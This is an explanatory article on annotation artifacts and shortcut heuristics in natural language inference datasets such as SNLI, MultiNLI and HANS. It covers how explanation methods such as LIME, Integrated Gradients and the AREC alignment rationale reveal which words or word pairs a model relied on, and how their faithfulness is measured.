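# Using explanations to detect shortcuts in natural language inference models, and checking them against human judgment

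## What is natural language inference, and which shortcuts do models take?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A system receives a premise, which it must take as true, and a hypothesis. It labels the pair entailment if the hypothesis must then be true, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if the premise leaves the matter open. Researchers have treated the task as a test of language understanding, because labeling every pair correctly would require a command of word meaning, grammar and negation, as well as common knowledge.

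Neural networks began to do well on NLI once large datasets appeared in 2015. By 2018 several groups had found that a model can get a good part of its score from regularities in how people wrote the datasets, without working out how the two sentences relate. Accuracy does not distinguish correct answers based on these regularities from those based on the relation between the sentences. An explanation of an individual decision might make this distinction possible, if it accurately reflects what the model used and a reader can recognise an unsound reason.

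*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) illustrates all three labels with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because the premise mentions neither puppies nor a stick. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, because the dogs cannot run and sit at once.

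### How crowd workers wrote SNLI and MultiNLI

The example comes from the instructions for Bowman and colleagues' Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which contains 570,152 sentence pairs. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a photograph's caption but not the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true of the picture, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. The original caption was the premise and the new ones were the hypotheses, so each hypothesis was written to fit a label.

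"A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. SNLI annotators may assume that they are, because both sentences in a pair refer to one picture. To check the labels, the team showed about a tenth of the pairs to four more workers each. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed for 58%.

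Captions are short and concrete, which limits what a model can learn from them. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) therefore repeats the procedure with premises from ten genres of American English, including fiction, telephone conversations, government documents and travel guides. For each premise, annotators again wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The resulting corpus, MultiNLI, contains 433,000 pairs, produced by 387 annotators. Only five of the genres appear in the training data. Test items from those five form the "matched" set, and items from the other five form the "mismatched" set, which measures how well a model handles unfamiliar kinds of text. Individual annotators agreed with the final label in 88.7% of cases, about as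 often as in SNLI (89.0%).

### What the procedure left behind

A worker who has to invent three sentences for each of many captions will look for quick methods, and the quick methods leave traces. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, gave these traces the name by which the field knows them. An artifact is a regularity in a dataset that ties a surface feature to a label. To find artifacts, the team computed for each word and label the pointwise mutual information:

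PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) · p(label) ) ]

The value is zero if the word occurs under the label as often as chance would predict. With three equally common labels, the highest possible ratio inside the logarithm is 3, for a word that occurs under only one label. The team smoothed the counts heavily so that rare words would not dominate the lists.

Contradictions often contain negation words such as *nobody*, *no*, *never* and *nothing*, because denying the premise is the easiest way to write something false. *Sleeping* is also common because it rules out almost any activity that a photograph might show, and *cat* is common because so many of the captions describe dogs. A poster by Gururangan and colleagues gives a typical pair, in which "Three dogs racing on racetrack" becomes "Three cats race on a track."

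A neutral hypothesis needs a detail that the premise neither confirms nor rules out, and workers supplied it with modifiers (*tall*, *sad*, *popular*), superlatives, and clauses of cause or purpose. For example, given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she sells them to help provide for her family. For entailments, workers used more general terms than the premise did. They replaced *dog* with *animal*, *guitar* with *instrument*, an exact number with *some* or *at least*, and a man or a woman with a person. Length is also a clue to the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of the entailments have seven or fewer.

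The instructions may have caused part of this. The two-dogs example uses *animals* and *outdoors* in its entailment and a purpose clause in its neutral sentence, and Gururangan and colleagues suspect that it primed the workers. They also stress that artifacts don't make any individual item wrong. "There are animals outdoors" does follow from the premise, but the dataset contains far too many entailments of that kind.

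*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) measures the same thing more simply, as the share of a word's occurrences that fall under a given label, p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word). In its SNLI list, *Nobody* occurs 52 times, always in contradictions. *Sleeping* occurs 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions, and *tall* occurs 44 times, 93% of them under the neutral label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports a similar count, in which the phrase *nobody is* occurs only in contradictions.

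### How far the hypothesis alone will go

If the wording of the hypothesis reveals the label, a classifier should be able to predict it without the premise. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues tested this by training fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier that treats a sentence as a bag of words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. Poliak and colleagues tested it the same year by taking a neural NLI model and removing the part that encodes the premise. Both teams compared their scores, which are now historical, with the majority baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most frequent label.

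| Dataset | Majority baseline | Hypothesis only | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, test | 34.3% | 67.0% | Gururangan and colleagues |
| SNLI, test | 34.3% | 69.0% | Poliak and colleagues |
| MultiNLI matched, test | 35.4% | 53.9% | Gururangan and colleagues |
| MultiNLI matched, development | 35.5% | 55.5% | Poliak and colleagues |
| MultiNLI mismatched, test | 35.2% | 52.3% | Gururangan and colleagues |
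| MultiNLI mismatched, development | 35.2% | 55.2% | Poliak and colleagues |

A program that never receives the premise can correctly label about two thirds of SNLI and more than half of MultiNLI. Two teams using quite different classifiers got accuracies within about three points of each other, so the result probably does not depend on one model.

Poliak and colleagues ran the hypothesis-only test on ten datasets and clearly beat the majority baseline on six. Not every gain came from an artifact in the strict sense. On SPR, a dataset built automatically from annotations of the properties of participants in events, the hypothesis-only model reached 86.6% against a baseline of 65.4%, higher than the best published result for models given both sentences. Many SPR hypotheses state that something was sentient. "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false whatever the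 premise, so a model can get these right from knowledge of the world. Such a model still isn't inferring anything from the premise, but the shortcut isn't really a quirk of the annotators.

A hypothesis-only score shows that a dataset makes a shortcut available, but not whether a normal model, which sees both sentences, takes it. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into an "Easy" part, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and a "Hard" part, which it had not. They then trained three of the strongest NLI models of the day on the ordinary training data and scored them on each part. The best of the three, the Densely Interactive Inference Network, scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on Easy and 72.7% on Hard. On matched MultiNLI, it scored 77.0% overall, 87.6% on Easy and 64.1% on Hard. The other two models also scored lower on Hard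 items, and one of them fell to 55.8% on the Hard part of matched MultiNLI.

The team concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The results support some reliance, but do not establish how much. An accuracy of 72.7% is far above the one in three expected from guessing, so the model must also get a good deal of information from the premise. Items that a word-counting classifier gets wrong may also be harder for other reasons, such as a debatable label.

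The Hard part of SNLI also contains artifacts. Removing every contradiction that contains *no* leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed items, so it becomes a cue for those labels. Scores on Hard SNLI still rose later. In *Prompting for explanations improves Adversarial NLI. Is this true?*, Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues (2023) reported a score of 84.0%, now out of date, for T5-3B, a text-to-text model with three billion parameters that they fine-tuned to give only labels.

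### The lexical overlap heuristic and HANS

Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. Workers often wrote an entailment by deleting words from the caption. A model could learn the rule that a hypothesis follows whenever the premise contains all its words.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether models had adopted this rule, which they called the lexical overlap heuristic. A shortcut is a learned rule like this one that relies on an artifact instead of the relation between the sentences. They first counted the pairs in the MultiNLI training data in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, and found that 2,158 are entailments and 261 are not. Of the 261, 133 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the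 hypothesis ("I don't care", "I care"), and a model can handle those with a second crude rule about negation. Training on these data therefore does little to discourage the heuristic.

The ordinary test set has the same imbalance, so it cannot expose the problem. The team therefore generated a new one, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), around three heuristics, each a special case of the one before. The first applies when all the words in the hypothesis come from the premise. The second also requires them to form an unbroken run in the premise, and the third requires that run to be a constituent, a phrase or clause that forms a unit in the premise's grammar. The last two columns of the table give the 2019 accuracies of BERT, a network pretrained on a large body of text and then fine-tuned on MultiNLI.

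| Heuristic | What it takes the premise to entail | Pair on which it fails | BERT, entailed items | BERT, other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of words in the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
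| Constituent | Any complete constituent of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

For each heuristic, the team wrote five sentence templates in which it gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one. The resulting 30 subcases have 1,000 generated items each, for a total of 30,000. A few controls keep other cues out. Nearly every noun can plausibly be the subject or object of nearly every verb, so a model cannot reject a hypothesis just because it sounds odd. Items for the lexical overlap heuristic exclude cases that the subsequence or constituent heuristic also covers.

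HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for these sentences. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, though the sentence suggests otherwise. When a model trained on three labels answers "neutral" or "contradiction", the scorer counts either as non-entailment.

BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI, but its six HANS scores in the table average about 55%, close to chance. It was almost always right where the heuristic gives the right answer and almost always wrong where it does not, as a program would be if it labeled every pair with matching words "entailment". This split rules out general confusion about the sentences, because a model that guessed would get about half the items right under each label, and one that found the grammar difficult would make mistakes under both.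 The three older models in the study, one of which ignores word order altogether, came even closer to this pattern, scoring at most 11% on any group of non-entailed items.

People do not show this pattern of errors. Mechanical Turk workers found HANS fairly hard, labeling 76% of items correctly, but their accuracy was similar on entailed items (75%) and non-entailed items (77%). Three linguists reached 97% overall.

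BERT did not always follow the heuristic. McCoy and colleagues found that it rejected 39% of the false hypotheses built on a conjunction (such as the premise "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" with the hypothesis "The actor saw the doctor") but none of those that swap subject and object, so it had evidently learned some exceptions. Because every item in HANS has full overlap, HANS also cannot be used to test how BERT would treat equally artificial sentences without overlap. BERT's 84% on MultiNLI does at least rule out that it answers "entailment" to everything.

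The team then added 30,000 new items of the HANS type to the training data. BERT's score on HANS rose to almost 100% in every group, while its MultiNLI score moved from 84.1% to 84.4%. The same network could therefore do without the heuristic, although part of the gain may come from memorised templates, because when the team withheld some subcases from training, BERT improved on only some of them. The MultiNLI result is troubling for anyone who relies on benchmark scores, since two versions of BERT that followed very different rules scored almost the same.

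HANS results are informative only when accuracy is reported separately for each label. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) gave the language model GPT-4o each sentence together with a graph of its meaning. Accuracy rose from 82% to 87% on HANS but fell from 91% to 75% on MultiNLI. The graphs magnified small differences between the sentences, which made the model more likely to predict non-entailment in general. This bias raises accuracy on HANS, so a higher overall score there does not necessarily mean better reasoning.

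Min and colleagues (June 2025) report that GPT-4o, without examples in the prompt, scores 91% on MultiNLI and 82% on HANS. This is a large advance on BERT, though GPT-4o is an old model by late 2026. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT, which many studies of explanations still use, scores 84.6% on MultiNLI, 52.4% on HANS and 9.5% on the non-entailed overlap items. On SNLI, the best result cited in *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) is 94.7%, from a T5 model that a 2024 study trained further on synthetic data. Small prompted models do much worse. For example, *MERGE* (2025) reports about 74 to 76% for Llama-3.1-8B with a few examples in the prompt. Large language models also have their own biases on this task.

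### Shortcuts in a word and shortcuts between the sentences

The *nobody* rule and the overlap heuristic both raise scores without sound inference, but only the *nobody* rule can be traced to a single word. A pair of items from McCoy and colleagues illustrates this. Both have the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", which follows from the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" but not from "The actor was paid by the judge". The two premises contain the same words, so no word by itself carries any information about the label.

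The hypothesis-only test cannot detect overlap shortcuts, because measuring overlap requires both sentences. For example, on SICK, an older NLI dataset, the hypothesis-only model of Poliak and colleagues did no better than the majority baseline. Yet Lai and Hockenmaier found in 2014 that word overlap and negation predict SICK's labels well, as Gururangan and colleagues note.

The same caution applies to new datasets. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a test of cultural knowledge about Southeast Asia, reports that two language models fall to F1 scores between 21% and 29% without the premise, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing, and concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts. This is good evidence against obvious giveaway words, but it doesn't test for word overlap between premise and hypothesis. If the models weren't trained on the dataset's own hypotheses, they had no chance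 to learn its quirks, and even the evidence about giveaway words is weaker than the evidence from 2018.

The distinction between single-word cues and cues that span both sentences also matters when removing shortcuts. *UNMASK* compares ways of finding suspicious cues so that training can discount them. Discounting cues found with a single-word statistic raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed overlap items from 9.5% to about 40%. Accuracy reached 54% with a search that also allowed cues across both sentences, such as the ratio of their lengths. The second figure varied by 19 points over three training runs and the first comes from a single run, so the gap between the methods is uncertain. However, the single-word statistic cannot represent a cue that spans both sentences.

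Some cases lie in between. The length of a hypothesis is a property of one sentence, but not of any particular word in it. A negation that appears in the premise but not in the hypothesis is a visible word, but its effect depends on comparing the two sentences.

Explanations that mark individual words expose some shortcuts more easily than others. If a model answers "contradiction" because of *nobody*, marking that word may be enough to raise suspicion. If it answers "entailment" because of word overlap, the explanation will mark *actor*, *paid* and *judge*, but a careful reader would rely on those words too. To tell the shortcut from sound reasoning, a person has to know which words the model matched with each other and whether it used the grammar.

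### Rationale, faithfulness, plausibility

A rationale is an explanation that selects a small part of the input as enough for the prediction. Kavumba and colleagues describe models designed to first select a relevant part of the input and then predict the label from it.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to make its prediction. Suppose a model labels "Nobody is in a pool" a contradiction of a caption about a boy in a large pool, but does so only because of the word *nobody*, and would give the same label for any premise. A rationale containing only *nobody* is then faithful.

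Plausibility is how well an explanation matches the reasons people accept. For the same decision, a rationale that pairs *boy* with *nobody* is highly plausible, since the boy's presence is why the hypothesis is false. It is also unfaithful, because the word *boy* did not affect the model's decision. A reader who trusted this rationale would wrongly think the model had inferred the contradiction from the boy's presence.

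## How does an explanation show what a model relied on?

Most methods for explaining an NLI model's decision change part of the input or part of the computation and record the effect on the output. They differ in what they change and in the form of the result. *Alignment Rationale for Natural Language Inference* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates several of these methods with one sentence pair. The premise is "Passengers in a rusty yellow car driving down the street", and the hypothesis is "People walk through a store." The label is contradiction because people riding in a car on the street are not walking through a store.

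A model that answers "contradiction" may have compared *store* with *street*, or *walk* with *driving*. Or it may have relied on one word of the hypothesis and ignored the premise. A useful explanation would let a reader tell these cases apart.

### Scores for single words

An attribution is an explanation that gives every input feature a score for its influence on the prediction. In the simplest methods, the features are words. Leave-one-out deletes one word, runs the model again, and takes the drop in the probability of the predicted label as that word's score:

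score(i) = m(x)ⱼ − m(x without word i)ⱼ

In this formula, m(x)ⱼ is the probability that the model m gives the label j for the input x. Suppose a model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.95. If the probability falls to 0.60 without *store*, that word scores 0.35. If it stays at 0.95 without *rusty*, that word scores zero.

Leave-one-out can miss words the model used when other words support the same answer. The two sentences contradict each other twice, once over walking and driving and once over the store and the street. Deleting *store* leaves the first contradiction, so a model that used both might keep its answer after any single deletion. Every word would then score close to zero, although the model used several of them. Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this problem by averaging a word's effect over all possible sets of the other words. Calculating them exactly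 takes a lot of computation, since the example's 17 words and punctuation marks have 131,072 possible subsets. Programs therefore usually estimate the average from a sample of subsets.

LIME also deletes many words at once. It creates variants of the pair by removing random sets of words, such as "Passengers car driving street. People through store.", and records the model's output for each. Then it fits a simple model to these records, typically a weighted sum:

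output ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Each zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is absent, and the fitted weight wᵢ is the word's score. LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works with any kind of model. Its weighted sum approximates the model near this one input, and gives *store* the same contribution whether or not *street* is present.

Integrated Gradients uses the inside of the network instead. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, its embedding. The gradient of the output with respect to these numbers shows how the output would respond to a tiny change in them. A plain gradient can mislead when the model is already almost certain: at a probability of 0.999, a small change to *store* makes hardly any difference, even if that word produced the certainty. Integrated Gradients therefore adds up the gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline,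 such as embeddings filled with zeros, to the real input. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, write the method as:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

Here f is the model's output for the label, x is the input, b is the baseline, and α is the position on the path, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. A word's score is the sum of φᵢ over the numbers in its embedding. The scores add up to f(x) − f(b). If the model gives "contradiction" 0.95 for the real pair and 0.33 for the baseline, the method distributes 0.62 among the words. A different baseline would change both the total and how it is divided.

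### Rationales that keep only what suffices

An attribution gives every word and punctuation mark a score, whereas a rationale keeps only a few words. You can get a rationale by keeping the words whose attribution scores are above a threshold, or by building a model that can use only the selected text.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for models that give rationales, describes a design of the second kind, which Lei and co-authors proposed in 2016. One network reads the input and chooses which words to keep. A second network receives only those words and predicts the label. If the first network passes on only *driving*, *street*, *walk* and *store*, the second cannot have used *rusty*. DeYoung and colleagues treat such rationales as faithful by construction, assuming the two networks are independent. They may not be independent if they train together, because the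 first network still reads the whole input and could learn to signal the label through its choice of words.

Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, use the same network for both steps. Their model splits a document into sentences, makes a separate prediction from each one, and outputs the most confident prediction. The sentence that produced that prediction is the rationale. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the model reached 90.1% accuracy without training on human-marked rationales, against 90.2% for an ordinary BERT given the whole document. On film reviews, its accuracy was only 60.6%, against 90.1% for BERT. Glockner and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reviews containing evidence for both labels.

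A whole sentence is too coarse a unit for NLI because the premise is usually a single sentence. Glockner and colleagues also point out that their rationale doesn't show whether all the information in the chosen sentence mattered.

*Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (2025) describes a more recent design, in which a network marks single words of the premise as entailed or contradicted and a fixed rule turns the marks into a label. The label is contradiction if any word is marked contradicted, entailment if some words are marked entailed and none contradicted, and neutral otherwise. A reader can trace a "contradiction" label back to a mark on *street*. But it is still as hard as before to see why the network marked *street*, and the reason could be a shortcut.

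All three designs require a new model, so they cannot explain the decisions of one that is already trained. Post hoc methods, such as leave-one-out, LIME and Integrated Gradients, work after training and without changing the model. Because the model can still use the whole input, the faithfulness of these methods needs a separate test.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung and colleagues test faithfulness with two measures. For an input x, a rationale r and the predicted label j:

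comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x without r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted label's probability after removing the rationale, the words that the explanation marks as important. A large drop means that the model relied on those words. Sufficiency is the drop after removing everything else, so a small drop means that the rationale alone is nearly enough to support the prediction.

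For the rationale *street* and *store*, again with invented numbers, the model gives "contradiction" 0.95 on the full pair, 0.55 without these two words, and 0.90 with only these two words. Comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40, and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. The two words nearly suffice, but the model also has other evidence, presumably *walk* and *driving*. If *store* alone also gave 0.90, this shorter rationale would be just as sufficient, which would suggest that the model hardly needed the premise.

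For attributions, someone must decide how many of the top-scoring words count as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues avoid choosing a single cutoff by removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaging the changes. This average is called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). They computed it for a BERT-based model on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which annotators highlighted the words that justify each label.

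| Source of word scores | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Plain gradient | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| Attention weights | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Random scores | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME clearly did best on both measures. Attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to an average, did worse than random scores on sufficiency. Each position already contains information from its neighbours when the network applies these weights, so a high weight at *store* does not necessarily mean that the word *store* was important.

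Both measures can give the model input unlike anything in its training data, such as the fragment "street store", so a change in the output may come from the missing evidence or simply from the strange input. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which reviews the field, Sun (2026) lists this problem along with the loss of useful context. Sun also reports that word highlights with high faithfulness scores were not necessarily good indicators of how a model had used the text supplied to it. Failing these measures is therefore stronger evidence against an explanation than passing them is in its favour.

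### When the evidence is a relation between words

Here, as with the overlap heuristic, word scores do not show which words the model compared. If an attribution gives high scores to *street*, *car*, *walk* and *store*, the model may have matched *store* with *street* or with *car*, or it may have added up four separate clues.

*Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2023) specifies which relations justify each label. For a contradiction, at least one phrase in the hypothesis must exclude a phrase in the premise, as *store* excludes *street*. For an entailment, every part of the hypothesis must match something in the premise that means the same or is more specific, as *Passengers* is more specific than *People*. A neutral hypothesis contains a part that is more specific than the premise or has no counterpart in it. Each condition concerns a pair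 of phrases, so a score for a single word cannot express it.

A method that scores features one at a time has to divide the effect of a combination among them, as a small example from Baniecki and colleagues shows. The function f = x₁ + x₁x₂², with both inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of 0, has an output of 2. Half of that comes from x₁ alone and half from the combination of x₁ and x₂. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of 1.33 and x₂ a score of 0.67, while Shapley values give 1.5 and 0.5. Both pairs sum to 2, but the reader can't tell from either pair that x₂ has no effect without x₁. Similarly, a score for *store* mixes the word's effect alone with its effect alongside *street*.

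Several methods therefore give each pair of words a score. Integrated Hessians, for instance, applies Integrated Gradients twice, the second time to the scores from the first. Ray Choudhury and colleagues combine the word pairs into pairs of phrases. They treat the words as points in a network and the pair scores as links between them, then use a standard algorithm to find tightly linked groups.

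Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared single words, word pairs and phrase pairs as explanations on SNLI and FEVER, using the models BERT and BART. They gave each type of explanation the same number of words, so that phrase pairs had no advantage from being longer. Removing the most important single words did the most damage to a prediction (comprehensiveness), but keeping only the phrase pairs was better at preserving it (sufficiency). Phrase pairs also helped a second network the most in predicting the first model's answers.

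### How AREC searches for word pairs

Jiang and colleagues explain a model's prediction with an alignment rationale, a set of pairs that together suffice for that prediction. Each pair contains a word or phrase from the premise and one from the hypothesis. Their method, AREC (Alignment Rationale Explanation for Co-attention), works post hoc on models with co-attention, the component many NLI models use to match the words of two sentences.

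Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, built a model almost entirely out of this component, on the argument that matching small pieces of the sentences and combining the results is often enough for the task. Co-attention begins with a similarity score for every word pᵢ of the premise and every word hⱼ of the hypothesis, usually the dot product of their vectors:

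Sᵢⱼ = φ(pᵢ, hⱼ)

For the example, S has 11 rows and 6 columns, counting full stops, and so 66 entries. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Applying it along the rows gives the matrix Aᴾ, which shows how each premise word distributes its weight over the hypothesis. Applying it down the columns gives Aᴴ, which does the same for each hypothesis word:

Aᴾ (row i) = softmax(S, row i)

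Aᴴ (column j) = softmax(S, column j)

For each word, the model then uses these weights to average the word vectors in the other sentence. If most of the weight for *street* is on *store*, the average will mostly reflect *store*. The later layers use these averages to compare the two sentences.

AREC blocks some of these connections. It places a mask Z over both matrices, a table of zeros and ones with one entry per word pair, and multiplies each weight by the corresponding entry. A one leaves the connection between two words as it was, and a zero removes it. The task is to find a mask with few ones under which the model still behaves as before. AREC looks for the mask that minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

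λ₀L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

The first loss measures fidelity. A model produces three raw scores, or logits, one for each label, before it converts them into probabilities. L₀ is the distance between the original logits and those under the mask:

L₀ = ‖ M(P, H) − M_Z(P, H) ‖₂

P and H are the two sentences, M gives the logits of the unchanged model, and M_Z gives those of the masked model. Jiang and colleagues require the masked model to match all three logits, which leaves fewer candidate masks than requiring only the same label. Many different masks would preserve the label, and a reader would have no reason to prefer one of them.

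The second loss, L₁ = Σ zᵢⱼ, counts the word pairs that the mask keeps, which favours short explanations. The third, L₂, favours whole phrases. A pair of phrases forms a rectangle in the table of word pairs, so L₂ counts the two-by-two windows of neighbouring entries that contain exactly three ones, because three ones mean that the block is not a rectangle.

In the example, with BERT as the model, AREC keeps *People* paired with *Passengers*, *walk through* with *car driving*, and *store* with *street*. The *walk through* block covers four word pairs and the other two cover one each, so the rationale contains 6 of the 66 pairs. Removing only the entry for *through* and *car* from the mask would lower L₁ by one but raise L₂ by one, because the block would be missing a corner.

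Testing every mask is out of the question, since 66 entries allow about 7 × 10¹⁹ combinations. Gradient descent would be much faster, but it needs quantities that change smoothly, and an entry that is either zero or one does not. AREC therefore replaces each entry with a random variable that follows the HardConcrete distribution. Each variable has an adjustable parameter α, and the program draws a value in three steps:

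1. It draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes ẑ = σ((log α + log u − log(1 − u)) / τ), where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With the temperature τ at 0.2, most values of ẑ end up near 0 or near 1.
2. It stretches the range from (0, 1) to (−0.1, 1.1).
3. It sets everything below 0 to exactly 0 and everything above 1 to exactly 1.

At α = 1, an entry has about a 38% chance of being exactly 0 and the same chance of being exactly 1. Otherwise it falls in between. A larger α makes 1 more likely. All the randomness is in u, so the result changes smoothly with α, and gradient descent can adjust α for each of the 66 pairs. The program estimates L₀ by averaging over several sampled masks. It computes L₂ and an upper limit on L₁ directly from the probabilities. At the end, it sets every entry to 0 or 1, whichever is more probable.

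The weights of the three losses change during the search. Fidelity always has λ₀ = 1. The other two share the weight

λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.15 × SpAc

where SpAc is the share of the currently sampled masks that leave the predicted label unchanged. If 2 out of 10 samples keep the label, the weight is only 0.03, and the search concentrates on restoring the prediction. If all 10 keep it, the weight rises to 0.15 and the pressure towards a short, tidy rationale is at its strongest. Jiang and colleagues report that this greatly improved both the explanations and the stability of the search.

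### What the mask leaves open

The mask controls different things in different models. Jiang and colleagues applied AREC to the Decomposable Attention model (DA), the Enhanced LSTM (ESIM) and BERT. DA compares plain word vectors, so a mask entry for *street* and *store* concerns only those two words. ESIM first runs each sentence through an LSTM, a network that reads words in order, so its vector for *street* may also carry information about the car.

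In BERT, all words of both sentences attend to each other in every layer. AREC uses the same mask for all layers and attention heads, and masks only attention between premise words and hypothesis words, in either direction. The special markers at the start of the input and at the end of each sentence keep all their connections, so information about *driving* can still reach *walk* through a marker when the mask has cut the direct link. For BERT, the rationale therefore shows which direct links suffice for the prediction, but it may not be a complete list of the words that the model compared.

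The mask also leaves the words themselves in place. If a model answers "contradiction" because the hypothesis contains *nobody*, it may not need any links, and its rationale could be nearly empty or contain unimportant pairs. AREC is therefore better suited to shortcuts that involve both sentences than to single giveaway words.

### AREC compared with seven other methods

Jiang and colleagues trained the three models on SNLI and explained their decisions with AREC and seven other methods, all adapted to score word pairs. Six of the seven were leave-one-out, LIME, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, the co-attention weights themselves, and BackSelect, which removes pairs one at a time, starting with the least important. The seventh, DiffMask, also produces a mask, but it trains a separate network on a training set to predict the mask.

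The area over reservation curve (AORC) is a measure of faithfulness. It keeps the top-scoring k% of the co-attention weights, calculates how far the logits move from their original values, and sums these distances over different values of k. For AREC, the parameters α serve as scores. The other two measures are fidelity, which is L₀, and compactness, which is the share of pairs that the rationale keeps. Lower is better for all three.

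Six of the methods give scores but no rationale. To compare them with AREC, the team added pairs in order of score until each method's fidelity came within 0.1 of AREC's. Fidelity is therefore similar by design, and the useful comparison is how many pairs each method needed.

Two computer science postgraduates also rated explanations of 300 random SNLI test items. They scored from 1 to 5 how easy it was to read each explanation and understand the model's decision from it. Each cell of the table gives the SNLI results for DA, ESIM and BERT, in that order.

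| Method | AORC | Fidelity | Pairs kept (%) | Readability (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-attention weights | 0.60 / 0.24 / 0.52 | 0.45 / 0.29 / 0.45 | 42.5 / 8.7 / 27.9 | 2.70 / 3.75 / 2.19 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.12 / 1.01 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 0.25 / 0.44 | 57.8 / 42.9 / 45.5 | 2.42 / 2.67 / 2.47 |
| BackSelect | 1.15 / 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.43 / 0.25 / 0.45 | 57.1 / 41.1 / 41.3 | 2.60 / 2.71 / 2.74 |
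| LIME | 0.99 / 0.94 / 0.82 | 0.43 / 0.27 / 0.44 | 52.8 / 52.5 / 39.7 | 2.40 / 2.13 / 2.42 |
| Plain gradient | 1.42 / 2.84 / 1.77 | 0.42 / 0.20 / 0.39 | 65.7 / 73.4 / 75.6 | 1.68 / 1.42 / 1.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.83 / 2.99 / 1.45 | 0.35 / 0.21 / 0.42 | 63.9 / 80.3 / 59.8 | 2.14 / 1.69 / 2.28 |
| DiffMask | 0.54 / 0.51 / 0.62 | 1.28 / 1.21 / 1.00 | 2.8 / 3.9 / 14.4 | 3.98 / 3.92 / 3.08 |
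| AREC | 0.47 / 0.40 / 0.43 | 0.36 / 0.23 / 0.36 | 6.2 / 4.9 / 6.1 | 4.07 / 4.03 / 3.98 |

AREC preserves the model's output with about 5 to 6% of the word pairs. Most of the scoring methods need around half of the pairs or more, which is too many to read as a list of reasons. The two gradient methods have the worst AORC on all three models.

On ESIM, the plain co-attention weights have a better AORC than AREC (0.24 against 0.40). The team repeated the automatic measurements on HANS and on BNLI, a test set in which premise and hypothesis differ by one word or phrase. Over the nine combinations of model and dataset, AREC has the best AORC in five and co-attention in the other four. Jiang and colleagues call co-attention's results surprising, given the criticism of attention as an explanation, and refer to earlier evidence that attention is more faithful in tasks with two sentences. The test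 probably also favours co-attention, because it works by removing co-attention weights, and removing the smallest ones first changes the averages least.

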